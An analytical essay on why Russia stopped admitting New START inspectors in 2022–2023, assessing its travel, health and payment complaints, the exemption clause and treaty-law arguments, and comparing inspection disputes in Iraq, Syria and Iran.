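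Russia would still have objected on health grounds even if every transit country had issued visas. The daily American case count cited by the Russian Foreign Ministry was about 36 per 100,000 people, and the real number was higher because many Americans by then tested themselves at home or not at all. The risk to a visiting team was still moderate because American escorts controlled its movements, the host housed and fed it, and inspectors could speak to site staff only through the escorts. Both governments already kept inspectors apart from the surrounding population for security reasons, which would also have limited infection.

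A positive test during a visit would have been harder to handle. The treaty required the host to provide medical care and to get a team to its chosen site within 24 hours, but it had no rules for testing or quarantine. Under the annex, the team leader and the escort had to agree on the spot about any evacuation for illness. A host could have isolated a whole team over one infection, and the team might have suspected that the host was using the virus as an excuse to keep it from a particular missile. It therefore made sense to agree on rules in advance.

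By Bugos's account, the two governments had spent about a year trying to do so and had made progress. In TASS's *US statement sanctions don’t prevent Russia from New START inspections misleading*, the Russian embassy in Washington said on 20 August 2022 that the Bilateral Consultative Commission had resolved some obstacles "but by no means all of them". The embassy blamed sanctions for the rest. A few days later Antonov said the sides had solved a number of organisational and technical issues with inspecting during the pandemic.

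Antonov changed the emphasis at the start of September. In TASS's *US should contact with Russia for resumption of New START inspections*, he complained about flights and visas, then called for the two sides to settle "the remaining differences" on COVID-19 precautions. Neither government has published the draft rules, so it is unclear what those differences were. The embassy's August statement suggests they were small, since it attributed the outstanding problems to sanctions and not to the virus. This is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Ministry's claim on 8 August that the pandemic was the primary reality to consider. Reports of Russia's reasons for calling off the Cairo meeting in November do not mention the virus.

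The American vaccination rule for foreign visitors did not necessarily bar Russian inspectors. From 8 November 2021 President Biden required most foreign visitors arriving by air to be fully vaccinated. The United States recognised only vaccines cleared by its own regulator or the World Health Organization, which excluded Sputnik V, the main Russian vaccine. But Biden's proclamation exempted foreign officials travelling on A-1 and A-2 visas, the usual categories for diplomats and other government employees on official business.

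Treaty inspectors travelled on government business, so they almost certainly qualified for the exemption. Russian statements on inspections in August and September 2022 do not mention the vaccination rule or Sputnik V. The rule could still have caused practical problems, for example if an American base had its own vaccination policy for visitors, but it did not legally bar an official delegation from entering the country.

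On 12 June 2022 the United States also stopped requiring air passengers to show a negative COVID-19 test before departure, in the same month that it declared itself ready to receive Russian inspectors. Russia could have disagreed with the American view of the risk and asked for precautions such as testing or masks without closing its own sites, because inspectors who were worried about infection in the United States could have stayed at home.

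### Who paid, and with what

The ministry's statement of 8 August did not mention money. Ryabkov mentioned payments the next day but did not specify which services he meant. Under the treaty, Russia had little to pay for in the United States. The host paid for meals, lodging, work space, transport and urgent medical care during the visit, and had to provide hotel-type rooms at the point of entry. It also exempted the visitors' baggage and equipment from customs duties. Each side paid for its own travel to the host country and for servicing its airplane at the point of entry, which mainly meant fuel.

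The annex made the aircraft commander responsible for the servicing bill. *New START ABA* adds that he had to pay as soon as he received the service, and explains that this was meant to speed up payment by using "internationally accepted electronic charge cards". The rule was sensible in 2010, but in March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia, and cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad. American sanctions on Sberbank and VTB, the country's two largest banks, also made it much harder to pay by transfer. A commander paying in cash would have to carry a lot of it, since fuel for a long-range aircraft's trip home can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

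Ryabkov's complaint therefore had a real basis, more than the health argument did. The most direct cause was the card companies' decision to leave the Russian market, not a sanction on inspections. An aircraft stopping in a third country would have had the same trouble paying for fuel and landing fees there, with no treaty to appeal to.

The two governments could have solved the problem at the American airport fairly easily. Russian embassy or consular staff had to meet the team at the point of entry anyway, and could have paid from funds in the United States. Or the American side could have refuelled the aircraft and sent the embassy a bill. If American sanctions stood in the way, the Treasury could have licensed the payment. The treaty also allowed the Bilateral Consultative Commission to agree technical changes of this kind without an amendment, if they did not affect either side's substantive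 rights.

Antonov left payments out when he listed the obstacles Russia faced in late August and again in September. The two sides may have quietly found a solution, or he may have thought the issue too minor to mention. Either way, a fuel bill is unlikely to have kept Russian inspectors at home.

### The American measures of June 2023

On 1 June 2023 the United States revoked the visas it had issued to Russian inspectors and aircrew, denied pending applications, and withdrew the standing clearance numbers of Russian inspection aircraft. The State Department described this as refraining from "facilitating" inspections on American territory. It called the measures proportionate and reversible countermeasures and said the United States would lift them if Russia returned to compliance.

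The department said it had notified Russia in advance. *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023) reports that American and Russian officials had been in contact the week before, and that a State Department official said afterwards Russia had "refused to change" course. On 2 June Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting that the measures would uphold reciprocity and help ensure Russia "does not receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". In the same speech he offered Russia talks, without preconditions, on nuclear risks and a successor to New START. Peskov called the remarks important and positive, and Ryabkov said Russia would consider a formal proposal.

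In August 2022 Russia claimed that it could not in practice inspect American territory. This became true ten months later, when the United States withdrew the visas and clearance it had issued. Russia's complaint, however, had been about obstacles in third countries, and the American measures came too late to explain why Russia closed its sites or suspended the treaty.

The American measures of June 2023 had little practical effect, because Russia had shown no interest in sending a team, but they deprived the United States of a useful argument. Until then, Washington could answer any Russian complaint by inviting Moscow to announce an inspection and see whether the Americans let its inspectors in. Afterwards, Russia could not have tested that offer without first satisfying American demands about the rest of the treaty.

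Reversing the measures would also have taken time. The department could have restored a clearance number in a day, but inspectors would have had to get new visas, for which the treaty allowed 30 days. The lists of names would also have needed updating, since the treaty required both sides to update them every six months along with their weapons data, and Russia stopped sending that data in 2023. Even after a quick political settlement, it would probably have been several weeks before the first Russian team could land. Russia did not return to compliance before New START expired, so this was never tested.

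## The claim that access was unequal

Russia complained that the United States could still inspect Russia, while closed airspace, transit visas and payment problems kept Russia from inspecting the United States. The Russian Foreign Ministry spoke of "parity", the principle that both parties must be equally able to use their treaty rights, and said it was closing its sites to restore that equality.

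### Equal rights and unequal journeys

A government cannot use its right to eighteen inspections a year if its inspectors cannot reach the sites. If American teams had returned to Russia in August 2022 while Russian teams stayed at home, American officers would have counted the warheads on Russian missiles, while Russia would have had only American declarations and its own satellites to rely on.

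Russia also had a particular reason to check how many warheads American missiles carried. The missiles have room for more, so the United States could add warheads without building new missiles, and satellites would not see it. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) cites an estimate by Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists that the United States would have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia if both countries loaded their forces to the maximum.

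Russia had also complained for years about how the United States reduced its forces to the treaty limits. The United States had converted 56 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and then stopped counting them. Russia said the conversions had not been done in a way it could confirm. Counting these launchers and bombers again would raise the American total from 800, the treaty limit, to 897. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States replied that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could inspect them as the treaty allowed.

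Russia had few other ways to press its complaint. New START created no court that could have ordered Canada or Finland to open their airspace. The United States was best placed to persuade them, and because it wanted inspections back, closing Russian sites gave it a reason to try. American officials accepted the principle behind this tactic. Sullivan called reciprocity "a key tenet of strategic arms control" when he defended the countermeasures of June 2023.

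The treaty's text gives the Russian argument less support. Under Article IX, the parties were to exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, "on a parity basis", for the same number of launches on each side. Article XI gave each party a right to inspect without any such parity rule, so one side could have used all its inspections and the other none without either breaking the treaty. The ministry itself said only that the parties had "implied" parity and equality when they agreed to New START.

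The two sides' journeys had never been equally easy. American teams set out from bases in Germany and Japan, close to Russia, while Russia had no comparable allies near the United States. The principle of parity is much more persuasive as a requirement that each side be able to carry out inspections at all than as a requirement that inspections take both sides the same time and effort, because New START never promised the latter.

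### The American answer

The first American replies gave little detail. According to Bugos, the State Department said in August 2022 that it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential. A National Security Council spokesperson said that cooperation on inspections had to continue "even where geopolitical tensions are high". Price then said that the sanctions were compatible with New START and did not stop any Russian inspector from working in the United States, and the United States relied on these two claims from then on.

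The Americans had a strong case on the first claim. New START limited missiles, bombers and warheads and set out how each side could check the other's. It did not require either party to trade with the other or keep its airlines flying to the other's territory. The treaty duties that sanctions might have affected concerned visas, landing clearance and flight plans, and the United States left the visas and clearance in place until June 2023.

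The US claim that Russian inspectors could still travel to the United States was broadly right but sometimes overstated. On 1 February 2023 the State Department's spokesperson said there was "nothing preventing" them from travelling there, although the flight bans had closed the direct route from Moscow. The department was more careful in March, claiming only that Russian airplanes had "viable" routes.

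American officials argued that Russia could use its inspection rights if it chose to, and that the war was irrelevant to the treaty's usefulness. They did not claim that the journey was equally convenient for both sides. Their argument answers the charge that Russia had lost its right to inspect, but it does not address the extra burden on Russian teams. Neither government has said whether the United States offered in the confidential talks to ease that burden.

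### Obstacle or pretext

Russia never tested the barriers. It last gave notice of an inspection on 25 February 2020, but the pause in inspections that both sides had agreed to from March 2020 explains part of the gap that followed. The United States ended the pause in June 2022, and Russia suspended the treaty the following February. In the eight months between, Russia could have announced an inspection at 32 hours' notice but did not.

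When the American notice arrived in August, Russia had milder options than closing all its sites to inspection. It could have admitted the American team and announced its own visit for the same month, so that each government depended on the other's good faith. It could also have asked for help with a specific flight. Neither government has described such a request.

Earlier in 2022, Russia had refused another kind of inspection on health grounds when it had a strong military reason to keep inspectors away. The Vienna Document is a set of commitments among European and North American states to share information about their armed forces and accept inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) sets out what happened:

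- On 10 January Latvia announced an inspection starting in Bryansk, near the borders with Ukraine and Belarus, where Russian forces were gathering. Russia accepted the next day.
- On 21 January Russia cancelled the visit, citing a resurgence of COVID-19.
- On 24 February, the day it invaded Ukraine, it extended its pause on these inspections to 21 March.
- In May it made the pause indefinite, citing the Omicron variant.

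The department is not a neutral source, but no flight ban existed in January, and Latvia borders Russia. These facts make Russia's health argument of August 2022 harder to accept at face value. They do not prove that Russia's reasons for closing its nuclear sites were false, since the United States had itself agreed to the pandemic pause under New START.

Russia's reasons also changed over time. In August it cited flights, visas and the virus. By 1 February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association, Antonov was saying that arms control could not progress unless the United States gave up its policy of "inflicting strategic defeat on Russia". A week later the Foreign Ministry ruled out concessions on New START until Washington abandoned its "hostile policy". According to Bugos, Putin's terms for returning to the treaty were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France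 and Britain in arms control talks. Allowing Russian flights over Canada would not have met any of these later demands.

One of Russia's later reasons was serious. Ukraine struck the Engels bomber base, in southern Russia, with drones in December 2022. The Kremlin said American help had made such attacks possible and called it "insane" and "openly cynical" for Washington to ask to inspect the same facilities. The United States denied encouraging or enabling Ukrainian strikes inside Russia, and the State Department pointed out that the treaty let each side protect the safety and security of its inspected sites. A Russian commander could still reasonably have worried about letting American officers into a base under attack. But the strikes came four months after Russia closed its sites, so they cannot explain that decision.

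The dispute over converted launchers predated the war and gave Russia a reason to want inspections. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, argued in *New START's Uncertain Future* that full implementation of the treaty would let Russia pursue its complaint about the launchers. In August 2022, Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, had already listed the Trident launchers among the things worth seeing in the United States, in comments published by the Russian site dfnc.ru in *Temporary Measures*. He said Russia might sooner or later also want to look at new American weapons, including the Raider bomber and the Sentinel missile.

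Stefanovich also helps to explain why Russia could do without inspections. The two countries had managed without them since the spring of 2020, and both were fairly satisfied with their satellites and with the notifications, which were still working. He thought the American attempt to restart inspections had probably prompted Russia to close its sites. He also thought Russia would rather settle the terms formally, for example at a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. That was a sensible reading of Russia's position in August, but it became much harder to defend after Russia cancelled the commission's November session.

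Some American critics dismissed the travel complaint from the start. Schneider (2022) called the Russian rationale "clearly bogus" in *Trust Without Verification* and suspected that Russia was hiding extra warheads it had loaded onto its missiles. Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute sceptical of arms control with Russia, did not examine the routes or the visa rules. He inferred a hidden build-up mainly from Russian statements about how many warheads the missiles could carry and from a general's remark that 400 land-based missiles were on combat duty. However, missiles may carry fewer warheads than they can hold, and the general may have been counting differently from the treaty. The State Department, which had access to intelligence, found no large excess.

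Two specialists quoted by the Arms Control Association emphasized politics. Heather Williams, an American analyst, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control researcher, wrote that New START "is suspended because relations are bad, it's a political decision". Both were writing about the suspension of February 2023, and the evidence of a political motive is much stronger for that decision than for the closure the previous August.

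There is some evidence that Russia still wanted to keep the treaty working in August. Later that month, at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, Russia and the United States were prepared to accept a draft text that committed both to fully implementing New START and to holding talks on a successor. Russia then blocked the document for unrelated reasons. The airspace closures were real, the transit countries' replies remain unpublished, and the confidential talks may have included requests for help that would reflect better on Russia.

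Most plausibly, Russia had a genuine grievance about travel and used it to justify a much broader step than the grievance required. In August it may have hoped to trade access for concessions on flights and visas. By the end of November its officials were attributing their decisions mainly to the war.

### The exemption clause

In August 2022, Russia cited the exemption clause, paragraph 5 of Section I in Part Five of the protocol, as its legal basis. The clause, which dfnc.ru reproduces in full, let the inspected party "temporarily exempt" from inspection "appropriate facilities" subject to either type of inspection, and places where it was to exhibit weapons. It could do so only in exceptional cases and for purposes not inconsistent with the treaty, and it had to notify the other party through diplomatic channels and explain its reason.

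Russia met the formal requirements by sending a diplomatic notice, giving reasons and calling the step temporary. The clause set no time limit or maximum number of facilities, and it did not require the reason to lie at the site itself. On the Russian reading, a war that had closed most of the airspace between the two countries was an exceptional case, and restoring equal inspection rights served the treaty.

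The United States read the clause much more narrowly. In its January 2023 report to Congress, quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the State Department argued that the negotiators had meant the clause for "specific conditions" that hampered inspections at particular sites. A fire, a flood or a missile accident would be examples. The department called Russia's use of the clause invalid because Russia had named no condition at any site.

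The words "specific conditions" do not appear in the clause, and the department's argument relied on the intent of the negotiators, whose records are not public. But the wording also supports the American reading. "Appropriate facilities" suggests a selection of sites, not every site in the country. The clause also let the inspected party exempt its own facilities, whereas Russia's difficulties concerned its inspectors' journey to the United States, where it was the inspecting party. A flight ban over Canada did not make a Russian missile base harder to visit.

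The consequences of the Russian reading count against it even more. If a government could close all its sites for as long as it thought circumstances exceptional, the right to inspect would have depended on the host's consent, and the rest of the protocol's rules would have had little point. Under the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's words are read in light of its purpose as well as their ordinary meaning. By that standard, the American reading is better, although the drafters could have prevented the dispute by limiting how many sites a government could close and for how long.

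Russia could probably have used the clause properly after the drone attacks of December 2022. Even the American interpretation would have allowed a temporary exemption for Engels, because the damage or danger there was specific to that base. Russia instead kept every site closed, including submarine bases on the Pacific thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

### When a state may suspend a treaty

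By February 2023 Russia had shifted its argument from the exemption clause to general treaty law. Most of the relevant rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is unconnected with the Vienna Document. Russia is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

A party may suspend a treaty if the treaty's own terms allow it or if all the parties agree. Both sides had agreed to the pandemic pause in inspections. New START had no suspension clause, although Article XIV let either side withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Putin said Russia was not withdrawing. Russia therefore needed one of the few grounds on which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty by itself, and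 its Foreign Ministry claimed two.

#### Material breach

A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend all or part of the treaty. Russia accused the United States of exceeding the numerical limits, which were essential to the treaty's purpose. If the United States had exceeded them by 97 launchers and bombers, Russia would have had a strong case for suspension.

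The United States insisted that its conversion procedures fully complied with the treaty. Outsiders cannot settle that technical dispute without access to the launchers. Russia also faced a legal problem, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state loses the right to rely on a breach if it learns the facts and then agrees that the treaty should continue. Although Russia could answer that it had never accepted the conversions, it had been complaining about them for years when it agreed in February 2021 to extend New START to 2026.

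The travel restrictions make a weaker case for a material breach. Finland, Canada and the other countries on the route closed their airspace under their own laws. The ministry called the restrictions "US-inspired", but encouraging another government's decision does not normally make a state responsible for it. Russia would have had to show that the United States itself had broken a duty under the treaty, for example by rejecting a flight plan, but Russia had not submitted one.

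#### Changed circumstances

The other ground was a fundamental change of circumstances. The convention deliberately makes this hard to prove. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams on the Danube on that basis. It held that the stability of treaties requires states to rely on this ground only in exceptional cases.

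Russia argued that the American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on it contradicted the principles in New START's preamble, and that it would not have signed without those principles. Relations were far worse in 2023 than in 2010. But the two countries had limited their nuclear weapons because they were rivals, and earlier agreements had survived severe crises. The war did not change Russia's obligations under the treaty, which were to stay under three numerical limits, report its forces and admit inspectors.

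The convention also bars a state from relying on a change it caused by breaking an international obligation owed to the other party. Western sanctions and military aid to Ukraine followed the Russian invasion. The United Nations Charter prohibits such uses of force, an obligation Russia owes to every member, including the United States. Russia denies that its invasion was unlawful, but 141 states voted in the General Assembly in March 2022 to deplore it as aggression.

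Russia's procedure was also irregular. A state claiming one of these grounds should notify the other party and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for an objection. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day, according to the U.S. State Department. The American judgement that the suspension was legally invalid is therefore well founded, whoever was right about the Trident launchers.

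#### Countermeasures

The United States responded with countermeasures instead of a suspension of its own. A countermeasure leaves the whole treaty in force, and the injured state only stops meeting some of its obligations for a time.

The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the accepted conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The other state must first have broken an obligation. The injured state must call on it to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the other side complies. It may not involve force or breaches of basic human rights. A government that takes countermeasures after wrongly concluding that the other state broke an obligation is itself in breach.

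The American measures of 2023 broadly fit these conditions. Washington answered missing Russian data by withholding its own, and it said each time that it would reverse the step if Russia returned to compliance. In May 2023 it voluntarily published its overall totals, which showed 1,419 deployed warheads. For more than a decade, it had also withheld data from Russia and refused Russian inspections under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, after Russia suspended its own participation. The U.S. State Department noted that Russia had not challenged that response.

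Russia could also have tried to justify closing its sites in August 2022 as a countermeasure. Refusing an American team would have been a proportionate reply if the United States had turned back a Russian one, but Russia had no such refusal to cite. A countermeasure against the United States could not have been based on what Finland or Canada had done.

American officials were careful about legal labels. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes a finding of noncompliance, which is serious but often easy to fix, from a formal violation and from a material breach. The State Department found noncompliance in January 2023 and spoke of violations by June. Schneider had already called the Russian closure a material breach in September 2022. If the Biden administration had agreed, it could have suspended the treaty, but that would have freed Russia from limits that Washington wanted it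 to keep.

### Counting warheads without inspections

Each year the State Department had to tell the Senate whether Russia was complying with New START. In the spring of 2022 it certified that Russia was, although nobody had inspected a Russian site for two years. Schneider objected that the department had simply accepted Russian figures. His objection had some merit, since American inspectors saw no more of Russia's missiles in 2021 than in 2022. But in 2021 both sides had agreed to the pause in inspections, while in 2022 Russia refused an inspection and declared a total only one warhead below the limit.

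The report on 2022 was the first to find Russia in noncompliance. The department had less confidence in Russian warhead declarations and treated this as a serious concern, but it did not find that Russia had broken the limit. It judged that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

After the suspension, the department also lost the Russian data. Defence Blog reported in *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* that the department still judged that Russia had not engaged in significant activity above the limits as of 1 July 2023, but warned that its confidence would "diminish over time". Its confidence did diminish, and its report on 2024 accepted that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limits.

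That last report, from the U.S. State Department, explains that notifications supplemented the inspections and twice-yearly data by tracking changes between declarations. When a missile went into storage or a submarine entered long maintenance, its warheads stopped counting toward the total. Satellites could still follow the missiles and submarines, but the United States no longer had a declared warhead total to start from.

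The value of the inspections can be estimated from their chance of finding a false declaration. If Russia had 500 deployed missiles and had understated the number of warheads on 50 of them, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles, a year's worth, would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. The United States could have carried out about 35 such inspections between August 2022 and the treaty's expiry in February 2026, raising the chance to about 97 percent. If Russia had understated the number on only five missiles, the chance would have been about 10 percent in one year and 30 percent over the whole period.

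Inspections were thus good at exposing systematic cheating but poor at catching a handful of extra warheads. The uncertainty that remained in 2024 was about such a small number, so inspections alone would probably not have resolved it. Full data, notifications and inspections together would have reduced it, and the department called them "uniquely valuable" for that purpose.

Critics thought the department was too relaxed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called its reassurances on 2022 "little more than wishful thinking" and quoted Paula DeSutter, a former official in charge of verification, who rated the treaty's verifiability "very, very low". Their concern about a rapid build-up was plausible. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, wrote in 2019 that Russia could add several hundred warheads to its existing land-based missiles, and that some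 put the figure as high as a thousand. But in its reports on 2022 and 2024, the department found no sign that Russia had added warheads on that scale.

The department also judged that the Russian violations did not threaten American national security and that there was no strategic imbalance. The report covering 2024 appears to be the last of its kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written when New START expired, still relied on it for the most recent finding on Russian warheads. In December 2024 Russia again promised to respect the limits, but declined to discuss American doubts or provide information that might have eased them.

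## Inspectors and closed borders in Iran, Ukraine, Iraq and Syria

Other governments had blamed inspection disputes on air travel before Russia did. Inspectors working for the United Nations and other international bodies, and military observers flying under another arms control treaty, have faced closed airspace, refused visas and blocked roads. In some cases travel was the real obstacle, and in others it was a pretext for refusing inspections.

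### Iraq's ban on UN aircraft

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, and left the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM flew its people in through Bahrain on its own aircraft. The United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) lists 25 staff in the Bahrain office, 13 of them crew for Transall C-160 transport planes. Bahrain had agreed in writing to give the commission facilities, privileges and immunities, so only Iraq could block the route.

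On 7 January 1993 Iraq refused to let UN aircraft land in Baghdad. The United Nations' *Letter dated 10 January 1993 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1993) concerns Iraq's request that UN missions use Iraqi aircraft instead. UN sanctions had grounded Iraq's airline, and Iraq complained to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights that sick and elderly people were dying on the long road to Jordan. Iraq had a real grievance about the air embargo, but its proposal would have made inspectors depend on the government they were inspecting every time they arrived.

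On 8 and 11 January, the Security Council called the refusal a material breach of the ceasefire terms. Iraq then said it could not guarantee the safety of UN flights and, The Independent reported, pointed to the American jets patrolling the southern no-fly zone. Flying there was dangerous. American aircraft had shot down an Iraqi plane in the zone on 27 December, and the coalition bombed Iraqi missile sites on 13 January.

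On 16 January Iraq offered to admit UNSCOM's chartered aircraft case by case, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 January 1993 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1993). It would guarantee their safety only if they entered from Jordan. The condition made some sense, because aircraft from Jordan could have avoided the southern no-fly zone. UNSCOM rejected it as a restriction on its freedom of movement, according to a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Congress published by the George Bush Presidential Library (1993). Case-by-case approval would have allowed Iraq to refuse any visit it did not want.

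On 17 January American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Zaafaraniyah plant near Baghdad, which had made parts for Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The White House linked the strike to the obstruction of UN flights (Usborne and Fisk, 1993, *US fires missiles at Baghdad factory*). Two days later Iraq agreed to let flights resume "under the previous modalities", as UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, put it (Aita, 1993, *U.N. Expects to Resume Weapons Inspections in Iraq*). A 70-member team prepared to leave Bahrain on 21 January, two weeks after the ban began.

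Force probably contributed to Iraq's retreat, but the timing also suited Iraq, which presented the move as a goodwill gesture to Bill Clinton, who was about to take office, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The agreement restored the flights, but Iraq continued its obstruction. In February it threatened to shoot down a helicopter supporting an inspection, and in June it blocked the installation of monitoring cameras.

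### Syria and the visa for one expert

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban on chemical arms, in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American strikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, formed a team to resolve gaps in Syria's account of its stockpile. The team held its 24th round of talks with Syrian officials in February 2021. Syria then refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW declined to hold the next round without the expert.

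Syria said it would admit the other members of the team, but Security Council Resolution 2118 of 2013 required it to accept the personnel whom the OPCW or the UN designated. A government that can veto a team's most knowledgeable member can weaken an inspection without formally refusing it. Under New START, the inspecting side could have sent someone else from its list, but the Syrian talks depended on specialists who knew years of contradictory declarations.

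The OPCW sent a smaller team to Syria for limited work in January 2023, nearly two years after the last round of formal consultations, which later resumed. The larger dispute eased only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the organisation back.

Syria had also refused to cooperate with a separate OPCW team, which began work in 2019 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. The team worked from outside the country, using interviews, samples and satellite images, and in April 2020 it attributed three attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. Remote work was much less useful for establishing what remained in Syrian stores.

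### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Its safeguards agreement with Iran under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1974. IAEA inspectors visit declared sites, measure the uranium there and compare the results with Iran's records.

Israel attacked several of these sites on 13 June 2025, and Iran closed its airspace the same day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had been due on 13 June to make their first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had only just told them about. They cancelled the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant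 is.

IAEA inspectors stayed in Tehran throughout the twelve-day war. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. According to The National (2025), diplomats told Reuters that only a handful of inspectors remained and that some feared for their safety because Iranian officials and media were verbally attacking the agency.

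The last team of inspectors left Iran on 4 July. Iran International, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the team travelled by road to Armenia in coordination with the Iranian authorities. Israel National News, citing the same newspaper, reported that international flights had already resumed. Iran's airspace had therefore been closed for about three weeks at most, and inspectors could have returned through Armenia or by air if Iran had admitted them.

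The new law barred cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. In August Iran proposed that the agency submit requests "case by case" even for undamaged sites, much as Iraq had proposed for aircraft in 1993. For damaged sites, Iran offered to submit a report first and negotiate the terms of cooperation afterwards. The agency answered that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances, but offered to discuss methods that took account of Iran's security.

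Iran also withdrew its approval of two inspectors who had mistakenly taken some pages of a document about the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna. The agency had returned the pages, and it considered the withdrawal unjustified because they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

The agency inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August, in its first inspections in Iran since the war. On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi agreed on steps for resuming work at all declared sites. Iran was to follow its new internal procedures, which would make inspections possible, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

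#### The restored UN sanctions

At the end of September, UN sanctions on Iran returned under a procedure that Britain, France and Germany had started a month earlier. Iran, Russia and China disputed that this had any legal effect. The restored resolutions did not bar inspectors from Iran and, on paper, strengthened the agency's mandate by requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and the agency to verify the suspension.

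The sanctions helped end the Cairo agreement, which was meant to bring inspectors back. Araghchi had warned that Iran would treat the return of sanctions as ending the agreement. Iran declared it void but did not formally notify the agency at first, and by 12 November it had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions, and Iran formally terminated the agreement the same day.

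Inspectors had nevertheless regained some access. The IAEA (2025) told its board on 19 November that they had visited many of the facilities that the June strikes had not affected. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) later named Bushehr as the only facility inspected since the 2025 war. That claim is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's statement and fits the period after February 2026 much better.

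#### The second war and the position in November 2026

On 2 February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency once more stopped its work there. It returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), although Iran had reported several attacks on the site that spring.

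In the three months before that report, the agency visited none of Iran's other declared facilities, including the Tehran Research Reactor and other sites undamaged in the June 2025 strikes. Dangers at bombed sites, such as unexploded munitions or unstable tunnels, cannot explain why Iran refused visits to undamaged ones. Inspectors who could reach Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, could presumably also have reached Tehran.

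An interim deal with the United States in June required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium. Grossi said inspectors would visit, but Iran said this would happen only after a final agreement, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. The agency's board passed another resolution that month demanding access, and in September the UK government (2026) published a joint statement by four Western powers saying Iran had disregarded the resolution.

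Inspectors visited Bushehr again on 12–15 September. On 13 November the agency urged Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors to other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later the Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

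His suspicion resembles Russia's objection to American inspectors at the Engels bomber base after Ukrainian drones struck it. Iran had another reason for caution, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. But the IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, not officers of a government that had helped to attack the site. The agency had also offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns within the limits of the safeguards agreement.

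At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Najafi was right that the attacks had interrupted the inspections, but they do not explain Iran's later refusal to let them resume. An EU statement to the board cited the agency's finding that no technical reason kept inspectors out.

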